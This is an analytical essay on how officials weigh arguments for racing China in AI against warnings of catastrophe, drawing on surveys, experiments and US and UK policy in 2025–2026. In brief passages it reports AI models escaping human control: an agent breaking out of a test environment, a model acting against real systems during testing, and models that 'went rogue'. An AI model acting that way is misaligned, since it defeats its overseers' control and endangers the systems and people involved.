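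Legislators had to choose between two statements. The first was that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its social and ethical risks won't be too difficult to address. The second was that the risks are a major concern and innovators need to take them more seriously. Most legislators (73%) chose the second, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. Most (65%) also thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

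The choice was slightly awkward because the first statement combined two claims. A legislator who thought the benefits tremendous but the risks hard to manage had to pick the second, and so appeared to care little for innovation. Neither statement mentioned a foreign rival or mass death. The 73% therefore took social and ethical risks seriously, but we can't count them as supporters of the safety argument.

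Democrats and Republicans disagreed, however, about remedies. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, but only 38% of Republicans did, and most Republicans wanted looser oversight. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building up the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Legislators from both parties may therefore accept that a catastrophic risk is serious but divide along party lines when an adviser proposes an agency to deal with it.

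Jacobson and colleagues found something similar when they traced four episodes of AI legislation. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the supporters talked about transparency instead, and the bill passed unanimously. In Colorado in 2021, both sides debated a bill on insurance pricing largely in terms of racial discrimination, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill on facial recognition won some Republican support, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

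These cases are weak evidence of framing effects in real legislatures, because more than the framing varied. The Idaho bill's sponsors removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, so a legislator who came to support the bill may have been responding to a weaker law. The two Colorado bills covered different industries and had different witnesses. Six academics testified for the facial recognition bill, while none testified on the insurance bill. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, and bills that failed might show a different pattern.

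Researchers surveyed 524 local elected officials across the United States in April and May 2022, and another 504 in May and June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation grew between the two surveys, particularly among Republicans. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from everything else that happened that year, though ChatGPT is the obvious explanation. The change suggests that many officials hadn't yet settled on a view of AI, which would leave less room for motivated reasoning.

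All of these surveys are now historical evidence. They describe what officials thought before the systems that now worry governments existed.

### What security practitioners said in 2026

The most recent survey covers people who might receive a warning of AI catastrophe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most (87%) work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The group includes retired generals, former senior White House staff and intelligence leaders.

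In one question, respondents estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75% and clustered near the two ends of that range, so the median does not represent a consensus.

Some of the disagreement is probably about what the question means. An AI agent that breaks out of a test environment for an afternoon is arguably outside human control, and so is a system that nobody can ever switch off again. The respondents' other answers suggest that many were thinking of something milder than disaster. Only 26% put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or higher. Most gave a lower one, typically between 1% and 5%, even though this question covered 24 years instead of ten. A majority put the chance of human extinction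 within 50 years below 1%.

Officials who quote the 33% as a probability of catastrophe would therefore be misusing it.

Respondents also answered a question about how large a risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. This is close to the choice between the race argument and the safety argument. About 35% of respondents set the limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or higher, and 24% said they were too uncertain to name one.

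Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared each person's limit with the same person's estimate of the risk. Their main result is that 61% rated the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable, but this figure needs several qualifications.

Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put it in the same range, and 39% put it in a lower one. Someone who chose the 1% to 5% range for both might think the risk is 2% and accept up to 4%. So the share whose estimate reached or exceeded their limit could be anywhere from 45% to 61%. The survey report says in one place that "most" respondents believe the risk already exceeds their threshold, but its figures don't establish that.

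The 61% comes to 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. If the 55 people who gave no definite answer had given one, the share could have been anywhere from 31%, if none of them rated the risk at or above their limits, to 80%, if all of them did. The people who did answer may well resemble the rest, but those willing to name an acceptable chance of mass death are an unusual group, and it isn't obvious whether they are more or less worried than their colleagues.

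Even an official whose estimate of the risk exceeds her limit may not want to slow down, because she may believe that a rival would build the dangerous systems anyway. If so, American restraint would give up the benefits and leave most of the risk. When asked directly about the balance between speed and safety, 38% of respondents chose "balanced", 32% leaned towards safety and 29% leaned towards speed. The survey report describes this as slightly skewed toward caution, but in a sample of this size the difference is three or four people.

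Many respondents seem to accept both arguments, so sorting officials into racers and safety advocates will misdescribe a lot of them. In line with the race argument, respondents ranked the loss of American technological superiority to an adversary's AI among their top three concerns about military AI. But 54% also expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China (7% expected it to reduce that risk), and 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons.

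They agreed much more about specific prohibitions. Nearly all (96%) said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. People can agree on such a rule without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, so it may be easier to get officials to act on rules than on probabilities.

### How far to trust the survey

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. As they acknowledge, this probably attracted people who already think AI is important. More than 93% of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, which can't be true of American security officials in general. The sample is therefore a poor guide to the generals and legislators who read AI briefings, though it may represent the specialists who write them fairly well.

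The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was a partner in the project. It is an advocacy group that has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, says that its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and there is no reason to think that anyone altered the answers. A sponsor's interests are more likely to affect the choice of questions and which results come first in the summary. A group that wanted faster development might have reported, from the same data, that 39% of those who answered considered the risk to be within acceptable limits.

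The more basic limitation is that everyone read the same questions. Respondents weren't randomly assigned to estimate either the chance that AI will escape human control or the chance that it will stay under control, so the survey can't detect a framing effect. The response options also always appeared in the same order, which may have led people to choose the ones near the top more often. Asking about catastrophe on its own may have inflated the estimates, as asking about single possibilities did for the officials at military colleges.

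(The answers may already be out of date. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI published its account of a security incident in which one of its models acted against real systems during testing. Other developers reported incidents soon afterwards.)

The survey therefore tells us what some well-informed officials believe. It can't tell us whether their beliefs are biased, or what would change them.

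### Can the public stand in for officials?

Officials are hard to recruit, so it would help if researchers could test AI messages on the public and apply the results to officials. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 treatments from 26 studies that had tested them on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. For each treatment, he checked whether the effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on the public.

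The two groups differed significantly in 39 of the 162 comparisons, or 24%. About eight would pass the usual test by chance even if the groups were identical, so Kertzer applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. That left 19, or 12%, and he concluded that the two groups don't differ significantly 88% of the time.

This is encouraging for using the public as a substitute for officials, but a difference that isn't significant may still be large. Suppose an experiment includes 100 officials and 1,000 members of the public, and half of each group reads each of two wordings. If they choose between two about equally popular options, the wording's effects on the two groups must differ by roughly 21 percentage points to be significant. If the wording moved the public by 20 points and officials not at all, the difference would not be significant about half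 the time.

The correction makes this worse because Kertzer claims that the groups are similar, and a stricter test of difference makes it easier to conclude that they are. The correction is a sensible precaution for someone who wants to claim that the groups differ, since it reduces false findings of difference.

Guntermann and Lenz reanalysed the data for their replication. They dropped 23 treatments that didn't belong, such as placebos that nobody expected to work, and combined similar treatments from the same study to make the comparisons more precise. They then looked separately at treatments that had clearly affected somebody.

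| Treatments compared | Number | Groups differ, before correction | Groups differ, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's full set | 162 | 24% | 12% |
| After dropping and combining some | 90 | 36% | 23% |
| Clear effect on the public | 28 | 46% | 43% |
| Clear effect on elites | 30 | 63% | 63% |

Most of the treatments had no clear effect on either group, so they reveal little about whether officials and the public think alike. (The replication is inconsistent about whether the 28 and 30 are out of 90, 139 or 162 treatments, but they are a minority on any of these counts.)

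The last two rows probably exaggerate the differences, though. Chance makes some effects look larger than they are, and those effects are the most likely to count as clear. Selecting treatments with a clear effect on elites therefore favors cases where chance inflated the elite result, which widens the apparent gap with the public. The true rate of disagreement for treatments that work is likely above Kertzer's 12% and below 63%, a range too wide to be very helpful.

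Kertzer also compared the two groups' opinions on foreign policy. After he adjusted for demographic differences, the correlation between elite and public opinion ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, depending on the year. Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 when they compared people in the experiments' control groups. A high correlation means that the options that appeal most to the public also tend to appeal most to elites, but the share of each group that supports them can differ. If support for every military programme were 15 points higher among officials than among the public, the correlation could still be perfect.

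The public seems to be a better stand-in for elites in tests of well-established psychological biases than in other experiments. Guntermann and Lenz separated out these tests, and their counts imply that elites and the public differed in 5 of 24 of them, compared with 27 of the other 66, before any correction. With so few tests, the gap could be due to chance, but it fits the earlier evidence, in which politicians and citizens reacted alike to the disease problem but differently to having to defend an answer.

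An experiment on the public is a reasonable guide to how officials will respond to "a 10% chance of disaster" and "a 90% chance of safety". It is a worse guide to how they will respond to the argument about an AI race with China, because that response depends on what people already believe about China and on whether they have a position to defend.

### How the public responds to race arguments

The best-known randomised test of arguments about an AI race comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019. Everyone read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a nationalist message about staying ahead, some read that the race could lead to war, and some read an appeal to humanity's shared interest in avoiding the dangers of AI. Everyone was then asked how much they agreed with investing more in military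 AI, and with cooperating with China to avoid an arms race.

The messages had little effect, except for the warning about war, which reduced support for investing in military AI. The nationalist message had no clear effect, perhaps because the introduction that everyone read had already presented much of the argument for racing. Many participants supported both investment and cooperation, so, like many security practitioners, they didn't see the two policies as opposites.

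This experiment is one of the few to test a race argument against a warning, and its results don't support the idea that the race argument is always more persuasive. But the warning was about war between two countries, a much more familiar danger than losing control of AI. The participants were members of the public surveyed in 2018, and each read only a short message.

Warnings of extinction may do worse. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. The paper is meant to help campaigners mobilise the public, but a message that fails to get people to join a campaign can still convince them that the danger is real, which matters more in a ministry. Officials whose job is to plan for disasters also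 don't need the danger to feel as personal as a threat to their jobs or children.

Ordinary polls ask everyone the same question, so they can't show how an argument changes people's views. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute favours regulating advanced AI, so it had a stake in the result, and few people would reject an off switch when the question mentions no drawbacks. Voters might answer differently after hearing the argument that safety standards would let China take the lead. Testing this would require giving that argument to a randomly chosen half of the respondents.

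The poll may still help predict what legislators do, because they want to be re-elected. A legislator who learns that 86% of voters want an off switch has a reason to vote for one, whatever she thinks of the danger.

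## How governments have answered race arguments and warnings

Surveys record what officials say about AI when their answers have no consequences. Governments made real decisions in 2025 and 2026, but these decisions have no control group, because each government heard many arguments at once and chose only once. A decision to race may come from bias, somebody's interests, new information, sound strategy, or a combination of these.

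New information, interests and bias leave somewhat different traces in policy. New information should change policy soon after it arrives, and mainly in the area it concerns. If interests are driving the change, it should follow officials' contact with the people who gain from it. Bias is the hardest to establish, because a critic has to show that officials broke some standard, such as treating welcome and unwelcome evidence alike, not just that they chose badly.

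### When racing makes sense

An unbiased official can still choose to race. Suppose she estimates how much racing would reduce the chance of losing the lead, and multiplies that by how bad losing it would be. She then estimates how much racing would increase the chance of catastrophe, and multiplies that by how bad a catastrophe would be. Racing is the better choice if the first product is larger.

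Suppose an official believes that racing cuts the chance of losing the lead by 30 percentage points, and she counts that loss as 10 units of harm. She also believes that racing adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which she counts as 100 units. Racing then prevents 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of expected harm and adds 0.02 × 100 = 2, so she should race. A colleague who accepts her probabilities but counts the catastrophe as 200 units gets 0.02 × 200 = 4 units of added harm, and should hold back. The two choices are equal if a catastrophe counts as 150 units. Neither official has made an error, since no experiment can determine how many units of harm a catastrophe is worth.

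| Situation | Harm avoided by racing | Harm added by racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | Race |
| Colleague who counts catastrophe as twice as bad | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.02 × 200 = 4 | Hold back |
| Colleague, if the rival would build the dangerous systems anyway | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.005 × 200 = 1 | Race |
| First official, if the rival would slow down too | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | Hold back |

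All the numbers are invented. The last two rows show why the rival's behaviour matters so much. The decision depends on how much one country's choice changes the risk, not on the total risk. An official who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can still reasonably race if she thinks it would be 9.5% if her country stayed out of the race.

The calculation leaves out the peaceful benefits of faster AI and includes only all-or-nothing choices, though real policies are often in between. Testing models before release might remove much of the added risk while shortening the lead only slightly, in which case an official could favour both racing and testing.

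### The race argument in American documents

The Trump administration set out its race argument in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and that America must win this race as it won the space race. This argument is about how bad losing would be, and the introduction does not estimate how large the American lead is or how much it would grow if regulation were lighter.

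The plan does concede that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood". It recommends research on explaining and controlling them, government testing for national security risks, and investment in biosecurity. But its stated reason for the research is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. On this view, safety research helps a country win the race, so the race argument and the warnings hardly conflict.

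The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects endorsements of the plan, including one from the chief executive of the software company Box, who praised the removal of roadblocks. These endorsements show that the policy suited companies. We'd expect that if companies had shaped the policy, but also if officials had sincerely decided that fast private development was the way to win.

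The defense secretary was blunter in a strategy memo of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He told senior commanders that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its makers and users intend. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in law.

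The memo concerns how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, not how quickly companies develop it, though people sometimes quote this sentence as the government's view of the whole AI race. The ranking is probably right for much of that adoption, because a flawed office assistant does limited damage, while an army that is years behind in using AI may lose battles. But the secretary applied the same ranking to everything. His seven leading projects include both a general chatbot platform for three million staff and a network of AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A misaligned system would do far more harm in the agent network, so the ranking could easily be wrong there.

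Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the department for measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability. This is slightly unfair, because the secretary also asked for measures of each system's effect on missions. But he told project leaders to focus their monthly reports on speed, and his memo doesn't similarly order anyone to count alignment failures. If nobody counts them, the department will get steady evidence about the risk of moving slowly and very little about the risk of alignment failures. Its ranking of the two risks will then look correct whether or not it is, even if officials read all the evidence accurately.

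The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a later Navy strategy repeats the ranking. It also reports that daily users of the chatbot platform rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026.

### New models and a change of course

In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, announced a model called Mythos and limited it to selected customers because it appeared able to break into the computer systems of banks, companies and government agencies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable on AI that a House subcommittee held on 16 April. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that in running this race "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think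 tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

Soon afterwards, in early May, the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach of fast innovation without guardrails.

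President Trump was then due to sign an executive order on 21 May but put it off, saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

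He signed a revised version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. In the opening section, he attributes America's lead to the country's refusal to burden the industry with regulation. In a later section, he tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. He adds that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing.

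Interests probably explain the delay and one of the changes. In the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a managing director who was formerly counsel to the vice president called the order a minor win for the industry because the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30, but thought it otherwise much the same as earlier drafts. So the callers may have shortened the review by 60 days, but they didn't stop the policy. They may also have persuaded Trump with a good argument, since an executive with money at stake can still be right that 90 days is a long time in this industry.

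New information better explains why there is an order at all. The order came within two months of the Mythos announcement and deals with the danger that Mythos had made visible. Agencies decide which models it covers by testing their "advanced cyber capabilities", regardless of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or might escape human control. An administration that had accepted the general safety argument would probably have covered those dangers too. This one responded to a danger it could observe, which fits the experiments in which people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare, unseen losses. It also fits a sensible policy of regulating where the evidence is strongest.

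### Restraint in practice, racing in public

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group critical of both the safety and the race camps, argues that the department did exactly what the order had ruled out.

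Trump's written promise was only that one section of the order didn't authorise licensing, which leaves the government's other legal powers unchanged. It is also hard to attribute the export controls to the safety argument. They kept a dangerous capability away from foreigners, and someone who cares only about beating China could want that as much as someone who fears the capability itself.

The group also calls the order "schizophrenic" for praising light regulation and then setting up reviews. But an official can consistently want both a fast industry and a short test before release, just as many security practitioners told researchers that they feared both losing the lead and escalation. The stronger complaint is unpredictability, because a company can plan around a strict rule or a lax one, but not around controls that are imposed overnight and lifted 18 days later.

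By July the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official said the administration doesn't approve releases. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that on 4 August, after incidents in which models seemingly went rogue, officials met the leading companies to discuss reviewing models before launch. They finalised a framework for testing models that month, but it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

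Trump's public position had barely changed. In September he rejected calls for a slowdown, citing competition with China (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Judging the administration accurately therefore required looking at both its speeches, which showed how firmly it opposed slowing down, and the reviews, which showed most of its restraint.

The same dispute contains the best evidence of motivated reasoning in this record. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, and Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving. A year earlier, the White House had published companies' praise for its Action Plan as a point in the plan's favour. Officials who discount companies' warnings should also discount that praise, because praising light regulation is at least as self-serving as asking to be slowed down.

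The evidence isn't conclusive, however. The companies differed, and a leading developer could gain from rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. To show that officials were biased, we would need to know what they would have accepted as a sincere warning from a company before they heard this one.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and have a committee of each board review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the accord is voluntary but leaves open turning these steps into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"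 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

Electoral interest is an obvious explanation, because the meeting was held five weeks before the midterm elections to address Americans' fears about AI, but it doesn't fully explain why the work continued after the vote. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays that the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

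The accord also makes sense as strategy, since audits slow development only slightly. How much they improve safety depends on whether the people checking are free to report bad news. The companies choose their own auditors, and the government's testers may not be independent either. Staff at the federal centre for AI safety were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). An administration that has publicly committed itself to racing has a motive to interpret unwelcome test results favourably, and this arrangement brings it closer to the testers.

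### What members of Congress have said

In January 2026 a private individual posted an analysis of what every member of Congress had said in public about AI. One AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for statements. Another, GPT-4o, scored each member on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), how much they worried about a danger to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

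Only about 20 members seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously, and they came from both parties. The members most worried about human survival were mostly Democrats. Members of both parties talked about China, but the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about China.

These results are rough. The search found nothing substantial from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and their silence could mean indifference, caution or not sitting on a relevant committee. The author spot-checked the scores and called them noisy. On the China scale, a member who never mentioned China got the same zero as one who thought it irrelevant, though these are very different positions. Members also make public statements partly to appeal to voters, so the statements reflect which arguments members find useful as well as which they believe.

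The individual statements are more informative than the scores. Don Beyer, a Democrat, said that even a one in a thousand chance of human extinction deserves attention, because "one in a 1000 happens". Nancy Mace, a Republican, said that if China wins, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Either could be right, but both arguments need a further assumption. In the calculation above, an added risk of 1 in 1,000 outweighs the benefit of racing only if a catastrophe does more than 3,000 units of harm, or 300 times as much as losing the lead. Beyer may well think it does. Mace's claim holds only if losing to China would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe or if racing adds almost nothing to the danger.

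Bruce Westerman, another Republican, said that humankind might have been better off without discovering AI, but that it is now definitely a race. He seems to accept both the warnings and the race argument, and to think that America doesn't control the decision. Better evidence about China's intentions could change that strategic belief, but evidence about how dangerous AI is might not.

The analysis also predates Mythos. Crane was not among the 20 or so members it identified, but he was asking about destruction three months later.

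### The British parliamentarians who signed

ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has spent more than a year briefing British parliamentarians one at a time and asking them to sign a statement. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who leads this work, describes 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of these, and only staff attended the rest. By 5 May 2026 the group had 125 signatories, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Of the politicians who weren't already supporters when they met the group, about 48.5% signed.

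The last three figures come from an assessment that lgonza and a co-author wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found and which collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also commented on the draft, and the assessment concludes that ControlAI deserves more funding. The writers disclose all this, but it is still a reason to check the figures that are more favorable to ControlAI.

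They say the group includes about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, for instance. They seem to have divided all 125 signatories by the membership of the two Houses at Westminster, but 32 of the signatories don't sit in either House. Counting only the 93 who do gives about 6.6%. They also measure the campaign's length from December 2024, while García Martínez dates the first briefings and requests for support to September.

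The 48.5% rate is weaker evidence than it seems that officials will accept a warning of extinction when somebody explains it to them. It covers only people who agreed to a meeting, and a parliamentarian who gives half an hour to a group called ControlAI is likely to be open to its message. The rate also leaves out those who signed without a meeting or before one began. With a little over 160 meetings, it accounts for roughly 80 signatures at most, so a third or more of the signatories apparently didn't need the briefing.

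Signing also became easier as the list grew. Staffers and MPs who saw the first draft told the group that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction", and the earliest supporters thought they were taking a risk. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and MPs could see that people they trusted had joined. The first ten signatures are therefore better evidence of conviction than the last ten. (Following trusted colleagues isn't necessarily a bias, since a busy MP may have no better source on AI.)

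A signatory gives up little. The statement reports what Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have said about extinction, praises specialised AI for boosting growth, and warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It then asks the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation. It doesn't mention China or ask anyone to accept slower growth, so an MP who favours racing against China with specialised AI could sign it without inconsistency. lgonza and the co-author rate it as a demanding request, which is fair given its use of the word "extinction" but not given the policy it requests.

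Support for a specific power is a harder test. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, and the House had not considered it by May. Co-sponsors are always fewer than sympathisers, so the drop from 93 to 11 doesn't mean the others were insincere, and a vote would be much better evidence of support.

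ControlAI could learn more from its briefings by choosing at random which willing parliamentarians to meet first, then comparing their statements and votes with those of the willing parliamentarians it has yet to meet. At present nobody can tell how many of the signatories changed their minds and how many recorded a view they already held.

### Who gets to see ministers

ControlAI mostly reaches backbenchers, while companies talk to decision-makers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 documented ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry outnumbered other voices by 8.7 to 1, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

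These figures measure access, which is only an opportunity to influence. Ministers are supposed to meet companies that may build data centres in their country, and many of the meetings may not have concerned safety. The count also has the same authors as the assessment of ControlAI, though the count rests on public disclosures that anyone can check. Still, the imbalance could lead even unbiased ministers to make lopsided policy. If nine visitors in ten explain what regulation would cost and one explains what it would prevent, a minister who weighs everything she hears fairly will still understand the costs better than the benefits.

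### A call from a country that isn't in the lead

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

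An unbiased British official should favour international limits sooner than an equally unbiased American, because the same calculation gives different answers for the two countries. Britain has no overall lead to lose, so racing can't reduce its chance of losing one by anything like 30 points, but a catastrophe would harm it as much as anyone. If British officials do favour limits sooner, that doesn't by itself show that they reason better about catastrophe than American officials or are more easily frightened.

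New information may also have helped, since the call came after a summer and autumn of incidents. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May, but too much happened between then and the speech to credit the speech to a briefing.

Burnham has committed Britain to less at home. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. This order makes sense if he fears that companies would leave a country that regulated alone, in which case he accepts part of the race argument. But a government that wanted credit for caution without its drawbacks would choose the same order. What his government does if the G20 talks stall will help show which explanation is right.

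Gold (2026) writes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi Jinping's stance. If China would accept limits, the fourth row of the table applies and the case for racing weakens. But a country that is behind gains from any rule that slows the leader, so Xi would have reason to favour limits whether or not he meant to comply with them.

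### The best case for racing, and against it

The defenders' best argument is that American restraint wouldn't prevent much, because others would build dangerous systems anyway. Chinese developers kept releasing powerful models through the summer of 2026, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 16 July, which the Internet Governance Project calls the world's largest model with freely downloadable weights.

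A lead is also useful for safety. A country that is 12 months ahead can test a dangerous model for six months and still be first, while a country that is level with its rival would fall behind. And if the leader sets global standards, as the Action Plan predicts, then people who care about safety should want the leader to be a country they can influence. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* adds that the administration wants to achieve this lead by leaving companies free to innovate and invest.

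This argument depends on the leader giving up some of its lead to work on safety when the time comes. A government that treats any delay as a threat to its lead will find a reason not to, and Trump's remarks on 21 May are not encouraging.

The critics' best reply is that winning is worth little if the winner can't control what it has built. The Action Plan acknowledges that these systems are poorly understood. If there is an even chance that the winner loses control, and losing control makes the lead worthless, the lead's expected value falls from 10 units to 5. The benefit of racing then falls from 3 units to 1.5, which is less than the 2 units of added harm. The first official in the example should then hold back, even if her views on China and on how bad a catastrophe would be haven't changed.

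Rivals also respond to each other. If China speeds up because America does, both reach dangerous systems sooner and the gap between them stays the same. Racing would then raise the chance of catastrophe and do little to protect the lead.

In July, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They warned of "a real risk" that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signers know the technology and many have a financial interest in its growth, so their letter deserves more weight than a similar one from people with no such interest. Such an effort would need China's cooperation, and the Internet Governance Project finds it incoherent for Anthropic to support it while also wanting to deny China advanced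 chips. But the United States signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc, so it is possible to combine cooperation with export controls.

The same group also objects to the race argument on the grounds that there isn't really a national race, because chips, data and cloud services cross borders and customers choose freely between American and Chinese models. This is persuasive about commerce, where a Chinese success may do America little harm, but much less so about weapons, because an army can't count on buying its best systems from its enemy.

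The most important disagreement between those who argue for racing and those who warn about AI's risks is over what China would do if America slowed down. Where evidence is missing, officials are likely to rely on their existing attitudes to China. A government could get some evidence by proposing a small step that it and China can both verify, such as prompt notice of serious AI incidents, and seeing whether China keeps to it.

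## National AI programmes that were continued or stopped

Governments spend public money on AI whether they race or hold back, and they can stop at each budget review. Five programmes, three historical and two current, show little sign that officials keep funding AI projects because of what they have already spent. However, the two current programmes have barely reached the stage at which this could happen.

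### When continuing is right

To test for escalation in a real programme, we would have to hold its future costs and benefits fixed and see whether more past spending makes a government more likely to continue. The loan-programme vignette did not hold them fixed. Doing so is hard in a real programme because money already spent usually changes what the rest of the project will cost or achieve.

A computing centre that already owns half the chips it needs only has to buy the other half, so finishing it is cheaper than it was at the start, though closing it also becomes more attractive if another agency could use the chips. Closing a project tends to drive away valuable trained staff, and may mean paying contractors for broken contracts. Managers may have learned from their early mistakes, so past performance can understate how well they will do next. Continuing a project at low cost for a while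 also keeps open the option of finishing it if its prospects improve.

Take the public computing centre that has spent 600 million of a planned 1 billion. If the government closes it, it can sell the chips for 120 million but must pay contractors 40 million, for a net gain of 80 million. The right decision then depends on what an independent auditor thinks the finished centre would be worth. (All the figures are invented, in millions.)

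| | Modest demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of finishing | 500 | 300 |
| Remaining cost | 400 | 400 |
| Net gain from finishing | 100 | −100 |
| Net gain from closing | 80 | 80 |
| Better choice | Finish | Close |

If demand is modest, the government should finish the centre, because it would lose 500 million in total by finishing and 520 million by closing now. If demand is weak, it should close the centre, even though it has already spent the same amount.

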